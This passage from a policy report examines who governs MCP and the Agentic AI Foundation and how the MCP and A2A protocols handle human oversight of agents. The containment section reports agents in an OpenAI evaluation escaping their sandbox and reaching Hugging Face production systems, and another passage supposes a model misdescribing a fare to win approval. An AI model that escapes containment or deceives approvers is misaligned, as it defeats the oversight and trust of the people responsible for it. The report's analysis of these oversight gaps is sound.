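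There may be a second way to introduce fixed terms. Life tenure appears in the contributor ladder, which contributors can amend through the same kind of written proposal that MCP uses for changes to the specification. Core maintainers vote on these proposals. A maintainer could therefore sponsor one without waiting for a lead maintainer to suggest the change, but either lead maintainer could veto the result.

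Bucknall and colleagues consider the defence that a fast-growing project needs a small group at the top to keep it stable and coherent. They also accept that concentrated power might help security, because leaders could prioritise protective features. It could help oversight too. A lead maintainer who wanted MCP to require the user's confirmation before a payment would be well placed to get it adopted, but one who disliked the idea could block it alone. The defence would be more convincing if MCP's rules set an end date for the arrangement, but they do not, and only the two people with the most power can propose a new governance structure.

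### The people who sit in both places

The AAIF and MCP are more separate formally than in practice. Bucknall and colleagues found that all of MCP's lead and core maintainers work for the AAIF's eight Platinum members. Three of these maintainers also sit on the Technical Committee: the chair, who is a lead maintainer; the co-chair, who is a core maintainer; and Nick Cooper of OpenAI, a core maintainer who is also on the governing board.

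This overlap could matter if someone proposed a project that competed with MCP. The project would need five of the committee's eight votes, and those three people hold three. Without their support, it would need all five remaining votes, so a single absence would defeat it. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI could also veto it during the start-up period.

Some overlap is reasonable, because a committee that reviews agent protocols needs people who know how MCP works, and its maintainers know it best. Other organisations handle this problem with conflict-of-interest rules, but Bucknall and colleagues found no such policy at the AAIF. MCP has a narrow one. Under MCP's ladder, a core maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group must not share an employer with anyone involved, and ordinary maintainers are expected to put the project ahead of their employers' interests. No similar rule requires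 Technical Committee members to abstain when a rival to their own project comes up.

### The same seats at the CNCF and the PyTorch Foundation

Platinum members normally have guaranteed board seats at the Linux Foundation. The charters Bucknall and colleagues compared show that the AAIF gives unusually few seats to anyone else.

| Seats | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board: Platinum | One each, for at most eight members | One each | One each |
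| Board: Gold | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Board: Silver | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Board: others | None | The chairs of the technical committee and of the end users' advisory body; two elected committers | One for Associate members; one for the technical council |
| Technical committee or council | One per Platinum member | The board elects six, end users two, project maintainers one, and the committee itself two | One per Platinum member, one per three Gold members, and one per project on the council |

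The AAIF's eight Platinum members would need support from someone else to win a vote if its board followed the CNCF's or the PyTorch Foundation's rules. The AAIF has at least 32 Gold members and far more than 30 Silver ones. Under the CNCF's rules, its board would have 18 seats, with eight for Platinum members, three for Gold, three for Silver and four for others. The Platinum members' share would fall from 89% to 44%. Under the PyTorch Foundation's rules, the board would have about 23 seats, ten of them for Gold members, and the Platinum share would be about 35%.

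Large sponsors are powerful at the CNCF too. It has no cap on Platinum members and at most ten board seats for everyone else, so eleven Platinum members are enough for a majority. Its board also elects six of the eleven members of the technical committee. But a company that wants its own vote can buy one there, so more firms share the power. The AAIF's cap stops a ninth company from buying influence, which also protects the first eight from being outnumbered.

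FINOS (2024), the Linux Foundation's fund for open-source software in finance, initially capped its whole board at 22 representatives, rather than capping the number of companies that could join the top tier.

The CNCF has two further protections that the AAIF lacks. The values section of its charter commits it to neutrality and specifically to avoiding "pay-to-play" decisions. The CNCF also has an advisory body for end users, meaning members that use its technology in their own operations but do not sell it. Among the AAIF's Gold members, banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo might meet a similar definition. They would have to deal with the consequences if an agent made a wrong payment, so they have a direct interest in approvals and records. They now share one vote with companies that sell software for agents.

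### Whether dues buy technical control

The Linux Foundation usually answers such concerns as Perlow did, with the assurance that dues do not buy technical control. Leaders of the AAIF also emphasise its openness. Nalley writes that anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings, that all members can join its working groups, and that the Gold seat strengthens "inclusive, community-driven governance".

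For MCP, the documents support the reply. No membership tier comes with a maintainer role, and if a company stopped paying dues, its employees would keep their positions in the project. Companies can still gain influence by employing maintainers, but maintainers have to earn their roles through work on the project.

The reply is much less convincing for the foundation itself. Only Platinum members can appoint people to the Technical Committee, so $350,000 in dues comes with a vote on which protocols get the foundation's name, money and support. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page advertised this in April 2026, offering Platinum members "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". By October the wording had changed to "direct input" on strategy, project approvals and policy, but the seats were the same. The PyTorch Foundation gives technical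 seats to Gold members and projects as well as to Platinum members.

Other members can argue their case in open meetings and working groups, and a good argument may well persuade the people with votes. But observers can't vote, and Nalley's description of the Gold seat as inclusive is hard to reconcile with the numbers. Whether the arrangement amounts to capture depends on how the eight companies use it, which can't be determined from the charter alone.

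A non-profit that wants to influence how people oversee agents could spend $200,000 on Gold membership, as the Gates Foundation may have done, but it would get less than a thirtieth of a say in one of nine board votes. It could instead pay someone to work on MCP, which requires no dues. Under the contributor ladder, that person could become a maintainer after eight or nine months at the earliest, and a core maintainer with a vote on the specification about six months later. Core maintainers decide what MCP requires, but they are a deliberately small group and join by invitation, so this second promotion is not guaranteed.

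## What oversight requires and what the protocols now say

MCP's specification of 28 July 2026 recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse an agent's tool calls. The core maintainers could make this a requirement by voting to change a few words. Anyone proposing such a change first needs to know what supervising an agent involves and how much of it the protocols already cover.

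### The six oversight functions

Suppose a company lets its staff use the trip-booking agent and puts a travel manager in charge of it. The manager needs to know which agent is making a booking and for which employee, and needs to limit what the agent may buy. Some purchases are too expensive to leave to a general rule, so someone has to approve them one by one. If the agent starts booking the wrong week, someone has to stop it, and the manager then has to find out what it bought. Any of these safeguards can fail, so the manager also needs a way to limit the damage. These needs correspond to six functions:

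- Identity: people and other systems can tell which agent is acting and for whom.
- Permission: someone sets limits in advance on what the agent may do.
- Approval: a person decides on a particular consequential action before it happens.
- Record: people can find out afterwards what the agent did.
- Interruption: people can stop the agent while it is working.
- Containment: technical barriers limit the damage when the agent misbehaves or another safeguard fails.

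Permission and containment are easy to confuse. If the airline refuses any purchase over €500 from this agent, it is enforcing a permission. Giving the agent a card with only €500 on it is containment, because the balance limits its spending even when the airline's check fails.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) identifies similar needs by studying the shared systems outside an agent that influence how it affects the world. The paper gives these systems three purposes: attributing actions to agents and their users, shaping agents' interactions, and detecting and remedying harmful actions. Identity and records serve the first purpose. Permission, approval and containment serve the second, and interruption is part of the third. The paper also discusses rollbacks, which undo what an agent has done. None of the six functions covers rollbacks, so a manager who stops the agent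 before a second purchase still has to get a refund for the first.

Government work on agents has begun with the earlier items on the list. Bucknall and colleagues report that NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative has so far supported a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation and a request for comments on agent security.

### Which words bind, and whom

MCP and A2A both use the requirement terms defined in RFC 2119, an Internet Engineering Task Force document. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may skip for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks an option. A product that skips a SHOULD can therefore still comply with the specification.

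In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), words such as "must" bind only when they are in capitals, which weakens its strongest statement on oversight. The overview in the June 2026 draft of the July version includes the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". A host is the application that runs the model, such as a chatbot's desktop app. Because the "must" is in lower case, the sentence is a principle and not a requirement. The overview adds that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and that developers SHOULD build consent into their applications. The previous version has the same wording.

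Most of MCP's safety MUSTs cover how applications and servers handle credentials. The clauses about what users see and decide are mostly SHOULDs, and they apply to the application's developer.

AGENTS.md has no binding clauses. The format has no required fields, so developers can write whatever they like. If they write "ask before deleting any database", a well-behaved agent will probably comply. But the model receives the instruction as text alongside other text, and no other program checks whether the model followed it. An agent that can edit the project's files may also be able to edit AGENTS.md.

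### Identity

Under MCP, an application SHOULD send its name and version with every request, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The application supplies the name itself, so the name doesn't prove which application sent the request. An access token, a string that an authorisation server issues after the user logs in, is stronger evidence. The airline can use it to find the right customer account. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server that uses tokens to check that each one was meant for that server. The server also MUST NOT pass the token on to another service, a rule that Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) repeats. Otherwise the second service could treat the server as the user's own application.

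These rules are strict, but authorisation is OPTIONAL in MCP, so they apply only where a developer chooses to use them. Under the specification, servers that run on the user's own computer should take credentials from the local environment instead of using the scheme.

A2A is stricter about authenticating the caller. Under its specification, an agent MUST authenticate the requests it receives, though the agent's operator chooses the method. The caller can also check who published a signed agent card, but not whether the card describes the agent accurately.

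Neither protocol has a required field that names the person behind a request. An airline or a hotel may be able to identify that person from the credentials, but a company that uses one shared account for all its agents would look like a single customer.

### Permission

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to "implement proper access controls". This is a MUST, but "proper" is too vague for a conformance test, which can only check specific behavior, such as whether a server rejects a token meant for someone else.

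The more precise mechanism is the scope, a label for a type of access, such as "files:read". An application SHOULD request only the scopes it needs. If the agent attempts something beyond them, the server SHOULD refuse and name the missing scope, and the application can then send the user back to the authorisation server to grant it. A server MAY also hide the tools that a user's scopes do not cover. Scopes limit the types of action an agent can take, but MCP defines none for "one return flight to Lisbon, up to €500", so the airline would have to define its own.

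The July version requires every request to a remote server to name the tool in a header, a line that other programs can read without opening the message. Model Context Protocol (2026) introduced this so that gateways can direct and authorise traffic, but it may also help with oversight. The travel manager's company could use the header to block every call to a tool named "buy_ticket" unless the manager has approved it, even if the application has no such setting.

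A2A offers no equivalent. A request to another agent is free text, such as "book a room for the conference", and the receiving agent infers what to do. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that a policy written against named operations therefore has nothing to match. AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, has its own identity and permission system and so has an interest in pointing out gaps, but its description of the message format is easy to check. A2A does require an agent to check authorisation on every operation, which stops one customer from reading another's tasks. The operator decides what else the check covers.

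AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which belongs to an agent, from authority that belongs to one task and ends with it. Its own system currently provides standing authority. An agent with standing authority to buy flights can do so during any task, even one that only called for a list of prices.

### Approval

Under MCP's tools text, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. Applications SHOULD show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, ask the user for confirmation, and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. But the text "does not mandate any specific user interaction model", so an application that approves every call automatically can still comply if its developer has a reason.

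An application also has to decide which calls need a prompt. MCP provides some help through tool annotations, which let a server describe a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or reaching outside its local environment. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), people had filed five separate proposals for further annotations by March 2026. Under the specification, applications MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and an application that relied on the label would skip the prompt. The specification lets the application decide which servers to trust.

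The July version also lets the server start the approval. When a tool call needs a decision from the user, the server MAY return a result marked "input_required" with a question. The application gets an answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase welcomed this in the release announcement, because Supabase's tools can now confirm with the user before they create a paid project or run a query that deletes data. An airline could use the same mechanism to show the price and dates before it charges anyone. The version also defines an error for applications that lack a capability the server needs, so the airline could refuse to sell through an application that cannot ask its user questions.

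Under MCP, a server that acts as a go-between for another company's service MUST, in certain set-ups, obtain the user's consent for each new application that connects through it. Once the user has agreed, the rule does not apply to anything the agent does over the connection.

A2A represents approval as a state of the task. An agent can pause a task as "input required" when it needs information or a decision, or as "authorisation required" when it needs a credential or permission it does not have. The agent that delegated the task can then pause its own task in the same way, so the request travels up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. This is a strength because, if a hotel chain's agent relies on a payment company's agent, the payment agent's request can still reach the traveller.

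However, A2A does not list the actions that require a pause. According to the working draft quoted by AGNTCY, it also does not define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of an approval. If the traveller approves a €200 deposit, the protocol doesn't determine whether the approval covers a second deposit an hour later. The draft does say that an agent MUST NOT treat the pause itself as permission for anything. The agent also may not assume that a credential it obtained covers later messages in the same task, unless the operator, the credential's issuer or an A2A extension provides for that.

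### Record

MCP's tools text states that applications SHOULD "log tool usage for audit purposes", but it does not specify what a log entry contains, how long to keep it or who may read it. MCP also has a logging feature that lets a server send messages about its work to the application. The July version deprecated this feature, so it will still work for at least a year, but new products should not adopt it. Developers are to use OpenTelemetry or their system's ordinary error output instead.

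OpenTelemetry is an open-source CNCF project that gives software a common format for reporting what it does. It records work as spans, which are timed entries that can sit inside one another. Its conventions for generative AI define standard names for an agent's run, a model call and a tool call. The log of the Lisbon booking, called a trace, might show one span for the whole run, with the mailbox search, fare query and payment inside it. MCP now documents how a request can carry a trace's identifier, so that the airline's entries can be matched with the application's.

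These records contain only what the software reports about itself, so they omit what happened in any part of the program where a developer did not add reporting. Recording the contents of prompts and tool calls is also optional under the conventions, since they may be private, so a log may show that the agent called the payment tool but not the date it entered. Whoever stores an ordinary log can usually alter it.

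TRACE is a project for producing evidence of what ran. The general technique is to sign a record cryptographically so that any later change can be detected. If the signature comes from protected hardware, it can also show which program was running. An airline and a customer who disagree about a booking could both rely on such a record, even if neither trusts the other's logs. The record can show who made a statement and when, but not whether the statement is true, whether the program made a sensible decision, or whether the customer wanted the ticket.

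A2A keeps a history for each task, which the requesting agent can retrieve along with the task's current state. The agent doing the work may return less history than requested and may eventually delete the task. For simple exchanges, it can reply with a single message without creating a task. The history also excludes the agent's internal work. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A assumes the other agent is opaque, meaning outsiders do not see its tools, memory, model or plan. This protects companies' trade secrets. It also means the travel manager can see that the hotel's agent completed the booking but not how it chose the room.

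### Interruption

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) describes how an application can cancel a request that a server is still processing. For remote servers, the application closes the connection, which the server MUST treat as a cancellation. The protocol recommends, but does not require, that the server then stop working (SHOULD), and the server MAY ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or if the request "cannot be cancelled".

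This is reasonable for a payment that has already reached the bank. But users need to know in advance which requests a server cannot cancel, and the specification does not require advance notice.

MCP's cancellation also applies to one request at a time. To stop the agent, someone has to stop the loop in which the model keeps producing requests, and this loop runs inside the application. MCP does not require the application to have a stop button. Its closest provision is a recommendation that the interface SHOULD indicate when someone has requested cancellation.

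A2A has an operation for cancelling a whole task, and all implementations are supposed to support it, but the specification states that "success is not guaranteed". It also doesn't specify what should happen to agents that the cancelled agent had already put to work, so a hotel's agent could stop while the payment company's agent keeps running.

### Containment

MCP requires servers to limit how often an agent can call their tools, which slows down a runaway agent. Its texts on tools, authorisation and cancellation do not require agents or servers to run in a sandbox. An older feature, Roots, let an application specify which folders a server should work in. The July version deprecated it, and developers now pass folder names in tool inputs or set them in the server's configuration. The MCP Apps extension is better protected because, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the application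 displays a tool's interactive forms in a sandboxed frame, and any action started there goes through the same consent and audit steps as an ordinary tool call.

Containment depends mostly on the computer the agent runs on, so it makes sense for other software to provide it. The AAIF's project for this is OpenSandbox. The operator of a sandbox decides which files and network addresses the agent inside can access. If the trip-booking agent can reach only the mailbox, the airline and the hotel, it cannot send the traveller's passport number to anyone else, whatever the model produces.

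A sandbox can't make a permitted connection safe, though. The agent must be able to reach the airline to do its job, so isolation won't stop it from buying the wrong ticket. Sandboxes can also have flaws. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were supposed to solve a benchmark. The agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape their sandbox, gained internet access and reached production systems at Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help them finish. An operator who needs to contain a capable agent therefore needs several barriers, and should not give the agent valuable credentials.

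### What the specifications require, in one table

The table gives the strongest relevant clauses and the party that must carry out each one. AGENTS.md has no column because it contains no rule on any of the six functions.

| Function | MCP (28 July 2026) | A2A (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Application SHOULD send its name with each request. A server that uses authorisation MUST accept only tokens meant for it | Receiving agent MUST authenticate every request. Signed agent cards are optional |
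| Permission | Server MUST control access to its tools. Application SHOULD request only the scopes it needs. The authorisation scheme is OPTIONAL | Receiving agent MUST check authorisation on every operation. Its operator decides what the check covers |
| Approval | Application SHOULD let a person refuse tool calls. Server MAY pause a call to put a question to the user | An agent can pause a task for input or authorisation. No rule on when it has to, and the meaning of the answer is left open |
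| Record | Application SHOULD log tool use | The requesting agent can retrieve a task's state and history. No required log of actions |
| Interruption | Remote server MUST treat a disconnect as cancellation and SHOULD stop work | The requesting agent can cancel a task, without a guarantee of success |
| Containment | Server MUST limit the rate of tool calls. No sandbox required | Absent |

Both protocols are strictest about identity and permission, which also protect companies against outside attackers, and weakest on the functions that matter when a legitimate agent makes a mistake.

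### The trip-booking agent under these rules

Suppose the traveller's application uses MCP to reach the mailbox and the airline, and A2A to reach the hotel chain's agent. The traveller logs in to the airline and grants a scope for bookings. The agent then misreads the invitation and picks a non-refundable flight in the wrong week. The identity and permission rules don't stop the purchase, because the login is still valid and the scope covers it.

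The application SHOULD now show the flight and wait for confirmation. If the developer has switched prompts off for airlines the traveller has used before, the call goes through without confirmation. The airline MAY pause the call and return a question about the dates. The application's reply contains a field with the value "accept", and the airline cannot tell whether the traveller pressed a button or the application filled in the field automatically.

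Suppose the traveller did approve, and the connection fails just after the airline takes the money. The July version removed the mechanism for resuming a broken connection, so the request is lost. The application MUST send it again as a new request with a new number, and the airline may sell a second ticket. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, a newsletter from a company that builds web agents, quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency, the property that makes a request safe to repeat, "is not directly enforced by MCP". The airline can prevent the problem by giving each purchase its own reference and rejecting repeats, but this is the airline's decision.

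The hotel chain's agent, meanwhile, pauses its task to request authorisation for a deposit. The application passes the request to the traveller, who notices the wrong dates and presses stop. A good application then ends the model's loop, cancels the hotel task and warns that the flight is already paid for. The cancellation may fail under A2A, and MCP has no standard message for requesting a refund.

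Afterwards, the travel manager wants to know what happened. The application SHOULD have a log of its tool calls, and the hotel's agent may still have the task history. The airline controls its own records. If everyone used OpenTelemetry and passed on the same trace identifier, the manager could reconstruct the sequence of events in minutes. Otherwise, they would have to compare timestamps and emails.

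No one in this story violated a MUST requirement. The outcome depended on the application's developer, who could have prevented the mistake with a clear prompt showing the flight's dates next to those in the invitation.

### What no protocol can provide

A protocol can carry a request for approval, but it can't ensure that the request is accurate. If the model writes the explanation that the user sees, it can describe a non-refundable airfare as flexible, whether by mistake or to get the task finished. Showing the user the actual inputs to the tool helps, because they include the fare code and date that the airline will receive. A question from the airline's server also avoids relying on the model, though the airline has its own interest in the sale.

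Even accurate information may not be enough for an approver to catch a mistake. In the Lisbon example, the screen correctly shows the date the agent will book, but the agent misread the invitation. AGNTCY argues that an approver needs to see both the objective they set and the specific action the agent is requesting. Software cannot reliably check the action against an objective written in ordinary prose, so a person has to do it.

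A protocol can't make that person attentive either. If booking the trip takes 40 tool calls and two of them spend money, an application that requires confirmation for every call will show 38 prompts that hardly matter. A user who has clicked "accept" 30 times will probably not study the 31st prompt, even if it is for the payment. Similarly, even a complete log is useful only if someone reads it.

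### The case for a thin protocol

Many protocol designers would object that the table measures the wrong thing, because they think a protocol should move messages reliably and leave oversight to the application. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), the classic statement of this position, argues that some functions can be implemented completely only with information held by the programs at the ends of a connection. Approval seems to be one of these functions, since the application has information that MCP lacks, such as whether the user is a child, a travel manager or an overnight program with no person present.

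A strict rule could also do harm. If MCP required a human to confirm every tool call, the overnight program could comply only by faking the confirmation, and every application would have the 40-prompt problem. Developers can improve an application's prompts every week, while a change to the protocol affects thousands of products. Developers may also take the other MUSTs less seriously if nobody can test this one.

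The protocols' developers have largely taken this side. Granados, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation in *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, says the July version keeps MCP's core small and moves additional capabilities into optional extensions. Long-running tasks became one of these extensions. Safety rules can be lost in the move. Mindgard, an AI security testing company, points out that an accepted proposal required servers to check permissions on every request about a task, but that this requirement is missing from the specification published on 28 July. The rule would now have to come from the extension's own text.

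The thin-protocol argument is right that a protocol should not determine the user interface, such as what a prompt looks like or how often it appears. It is much less convincing where oversight has to cross from one company to another. The traveller's application can't show a deposit that the hotel's agent never reports, and it can't cancel a task unless the hotel's agent recognises the signal. These parts of oversight need a common format, and software can test many of them. A test could check, for example, whether a server that has requested a confirmation refuses to act without one. Saltzer and colleagues' argument allows this, since they accepted that a lower layer might usefully provide an incomplete version of a function.

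Extensions are a possible compromise. Under A2A, an agent can mark an extension as required and must then reject callers that do not support it. A careful hotel chain could insist on an extension that defines what a guest has approved, without waiting for A2A to change. But only companies that operate agents have this option. A hotel chain that earns more from non-refundable bookings has little reason to use it, and the traveller, who would pay for a mistaken booking, can't require the hotel to.

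## Getting a safety requirement into a specification

Suppose a consumer group wants MCP to require, not just recommend, that a person be able to refuse an agent's tool calls. The group has to write a formal proposal, persuade a working group to sponsor it, build a prototype and win the votes of five of the eight core maintainers. If the group starts in December 2026, the change is unlikely to take effect before September 2027.

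### MCP's proposal procedure

The formal proposal is a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document that describes a change and the reasons for it. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced SEPs on 31 July 2025, eight months after MCP's release, and took the idea from similar documents in the Python and Rust communities. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require a SEP for changes to a feature, changes that break compatibility with existing products, and anything controversial. Corrections and clarifications need only a pull request, a request to merge an edit into the project's files. The consumer group's edit changes no message, but it needs a SEP because it would put some existing applications in breach of the specification.

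As of late November 2026, the procedure has eight steps:

1. The author checks the idea against the project's roadmap.
2. The author takes it to the MCP working group for that area, and the group decides whether to sponsor it. The core maintainers can also sponsor a proposal but rarely do so for outsiders.
3. The author builds a working prototype. It can be rough, but a design document without code is not enough.
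4. Someone opens a pull request with the proposal. Under Model Context Protocol's contributor ladder, only people with Member status can do this, and that takes two to three months of participation. For anyone else, the sponsor or a leader of the working group opens it and names the author.
5. The sponsor, a person who acts for the working group, reviews the text and submits it to a queue. Release managers order the queue by fit with the roadmap, then by the date each proposal became ready.
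6. The core maintainers vote over seven days.
7. If they accept, the author adds the finished specification text, completes a reference implementation and, for most technical changes, supplies a conformance test. The sponsor then marks the proposal "Final".
8. The change takes effect in the next release of the specification.

Every proposal must also have a section on its security implications, even if there are none. The template has no section on human oversight.

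### Where a proposal can stall

The roadmap strongly affects how long a proposal waits. The version Model Context Protocol published on 16 November 2026 has five priority areas: messaging for long-running work, message transport, agent identity and enterprise security, the design of tools and their results, and software development kits. Proposals in these areas get faster review, while others face "a longer queue and a higher bar for justification".

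Parts of oversight fit within the five areas, although none of the areas is specifically about it. A shared way to cancel long-running work belongs under messaging. The identity area may also come to include "human-presence attestation", a way to show that a person is using the application. This would help the airline in the trip-booking example tell a person's confirmation from an automatic one. The maintainers describe this work only as under discussion.

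Priorities can change within months. In March, Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP Roadmap* (2026) put deeper security and authorisation work "on the horizon", meaning that the core maintainers would review proposals as time permitted but not organise the work themselves. By August, agent identity had become a priority, according to Model Context Protocol's *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026).

The requirement must next get through a working group. Model Context Protocol's *Working groups and interest groups* describes the process. Someone announces a proposal with a deadline of at least five days, or ten for a significant matter, and silence counts as consent. Any voting member can block it with a written objection, which must suggest an alternative or a way to resolve the problem. The group then votes, and if the vote doesn't settle the matter, the group's leader takes it to the core maintainers.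 The leader can also close a proposal that doesn't fit the roadmap, giving written reasons, and the proposal's author can appeal.

If no working group covers its subject, the consumer group could start one with the backing of two core maintainers or one lead maintainer. It might be easier to begin with the Security Interest Group, which lead maintainer Den Delimarsky co-leads, according to Model Context Protocol's *Expanding the MCP Maintainer Team* (2026). Interest groups discuss problems and cannot sponsor proposals, but they can set up a working group that can. If a proposal has no sponsor after 180 days, the maintainers mark it "dormant" and close its pull request. The author can revive it by finding a sponsor later.

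Sponsorship recently became harder to get. Under the July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, an outsider needed to convince only one maintainer to sponsor a proposal. Now a whole group has to agree. In return, the March roadmap had promised to let trusted working groups accept proposals in their own areas, to relieve what it called the bottleneck of full core review for every proposal. By November the groups could close proposals and withhold sponsorship, but the core maintainers still voted on every acceptance.

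In that vote, absences and abstentions do not count in favour. If four maintainers support the proposal, two oppose it and two stay away, it goes back to the author for revision. A significant change to the text during the vote returns the proposal to review and cancels the votes already cast. A lead maintainer can veto the result even after a majority votes in favour.

A proposal can also stall after acceptance, because it needs a conformance test before it can become Final. The author has to match every MUST and SHOULD to a check, or explain why there is none. Proposals that do not affect observable protocol behaviour are exempt. The consumer group's rule probably falls under this exemption, since a test program can check the messages an application sends but not whether a person had a button to refuse them. The exemption would save the group some work but leave the new MUST without an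 official test.

### The timetable

The Model Context Protocol maintainers announced a fixed release schedule in *Posts* on 11 November 2026. They will publish the specification twice a year, in March and September, and late proposals will wait for a later release. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, but every proposal in it must be Final by mid-January. An idea that has no sponsor in early December therefore has too little time to make that release.

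The September release is more realistic. Applying the announced intervals to its planned date of 28 September gives these approximate deadlines:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late January | Planning begins, and working groups suggest what to include |
| Late March | The core maintainers start reviewing proposals |
| Mid-July | Soft freeze: every proposal in the release must be Final and merged |
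| Mid-August | Test versions of the main software kits come out |
| Late August | Hard freeze: only critical fixes can go in, after a vote of the core maintainers |
| 28 September | Release |

A vote in early July would leave the author only days to finish the text and any test. The consumer group should therefore aim for a vote in April or May, which means finding a sponsor and building a prototype over the winter. If it misses the July deadline, it will have to wait until March 2028.

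### Core specification or extension

An author also has to choose between the core specification and an optional extension. The SEP guidelines recommend trying an idea as an extension first "where its shape allows". Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* sets out three stages:

- Experimental: a working group or interest group can start one without a SEP, and its content can change at any time.
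- Beta: the core maintainers have accepted a SEP, and at least one official software kit has an implementation.
- Stable: the core maintainers have accepted another SEP. The extension has a conformance test and two independent implementations that work together, one in an application and one in a server.

A further SEP can move a Beta or Stable extension into the core. The maintainers intend this for Tasks, the extension for long-running work.

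An extension is easier to start and improve, because its own maintainers approve most changes to it. But extensions are off by default at every stage, and a software kit can conform to MCP without supporting any of them. An extension would therefore defeat the consumer group's purpose, because the developer of an application that automatically approves every tool call would have no reason to switch it on.

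Extensions work better for safeguards that a server can require. A server may reject applications that lack an extension it needs, as under A2A. A bank, for example, could refuse transfers from any application that does not return a signed record of the customer's approval. The bank has reason to do so if it would otherwise have to refund mistaken transfers.

The core maintainers prefer extensions for some kinds of oversight too. In their March roadmap, they listed audit trails among the needs of large companies and expected most such work to become extensions, because company needs "shouldn't make the base protocol heavier for everyone else". That concern is fair for features only large companies need, but less convincing for a minimal record of an agent's actions, which private users also need when something goes wrong.

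Another option is to put a safeguard into a feature that developers already want. In November 2026 an MCP working group published a draft extension for moving files between applications and servers, a month after the group started work. The maintainers had set up the group because customers kept asking for the feature. Under the draft, the application gets the user's approval before it sends a file, or follows a policy set for the agent if no user is present. Anyone who needs file transfers would also get the approval step, though the draft may still change.

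### The AAIF's seven working groups

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has working groups separate from MCP's. The table lists their remits and leaders as of May 2026, taken from the AAIF's *Working Groups* page.

| Group | Remit | Chair | Co-chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | What reliability means for agents, how to manage failures and how to recover from them | Jordan Augé, Cisco | Casper Nielsen, Diagrid |
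| Agentic commerce | Discovery, negotiation and payment authorisation | Ilya Grigorik, Shopify | Rahul Bansal, OpenAI |
| Governance, risk and regulatory alignment | Risk classes, and how agent practices match laws such as the EU AI Act | Ryan Hagemann, IBM | Deborah Eng, JPMorgan Chase |
| Identity and trust | Portable identity, delegation and the flow of permissions between agents | Grant Miller, IBM | Alper Dedeoğlu, SAP |
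| Observability and traceability | Tracing what agents do across systems, audits and common measures | Pavan Sudheendra, Cisco | Matthew Lee, Datadog |
| Security and privacy | Good security practice and testing against attackers | Alexander Frazer, Runlayer | Junjie Bu, Google |
| Workflows and process integration | Handovers and roles in long business processes | Yaron Schneider, Diagrid | Adam Seligman, Workato |

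None of the seven chairs worked for a Platinum member, though the co-chairs from OpenAI and Google did. The consumer group could join these groups without paying dues if the foundation approved it as an Associate member.

Several groups deal with parts of human oversight. Nalley describes the identity group's task as including giving agents autonomy "while maintaining a human in the loop". The observability group covers records. The commerce group, whose leaders work for Shopify and OpenAI, handles payment authorisation. Both companies have an interest in purchases going through with few interruptions, but also in avoiding disputes over purchases nobody wanted.

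These groups can only make proposals to the governing board and the Technical Committee, where the Platinum companies hold nearly all the votes.

An AAIF working group cannot sponsor a SEP to change MCP itself, because only an MCP working group or the core maintainers can sponsor one. If the AAIF's identity group agreed on a rule for human approval, someone would have to take it to an MCP working group and start the procedure from the beginning. The AAIF group's support would still help, because IBM, SAP and others would already have discussed the rule, and the core maintainers look for evidence of consensus when they vote.

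### MCP Apps, an interface feature

MCP Apps, the extension for interactive forms and dashboards, shows how quickly a proposal can move when large sponsors want it. Its SEP dates from 21 November 2025, according to Model Context Protocol's index of proposals. MCP Apps launched 66 days later, 48 days after the AAIF launched.

But the work had begun earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic built the extension from working code, taken from OpenAI's Apps SDK and from MCP-UI, a community project. By late February, the products that supported it included ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Visual Studio Code, according to Nalley.

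MCP Apps, which Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp* describes as the first official extension, also launched before the July 2026 version of the specification. Until that version, extensions "had no formal process behind them," according to Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026). This was not much of an obstacle, because the makers of two leading applications had already agreed on the design and nobody else had to adopt it.

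Despite the speed, the specification includes some safeguards. Servers must declare their interface designs in advance so that an application can check them for security problems before displaying anything.

### The change of client registration method

MCP's scheme for authorising access to restricted servers took longer to fix. In an ordinary web service, a developer registers an application by hand before it can ask users for access. This does not suit MCP, because an agent may connect to a server that its developer has never heard of. The March 2025 version therefore used Dynamic Client Registration, in which the application registers itself with the server when it first connects.

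Bucknall and colleagues recount that this method left too much to server developers, who often lacked the expertise to implement it safely. Researchers later found flaws in nearly all the servers they tested. A proposal to replace the method dates from 7 July 2025, a few weeks before the SEP procedure existed. Under the new method, the application publishes a document about itself at a web address and uses that address as its identifier. The server can read the document and does not need to run a registration system.

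The replacement became part of the specification on 25 November 2025, eight months after the original method and less than five months after the proposal. That is reasonably fast for a security fix to a widely used protocol. By August 2026 the maintainers were calling it the preferred method.

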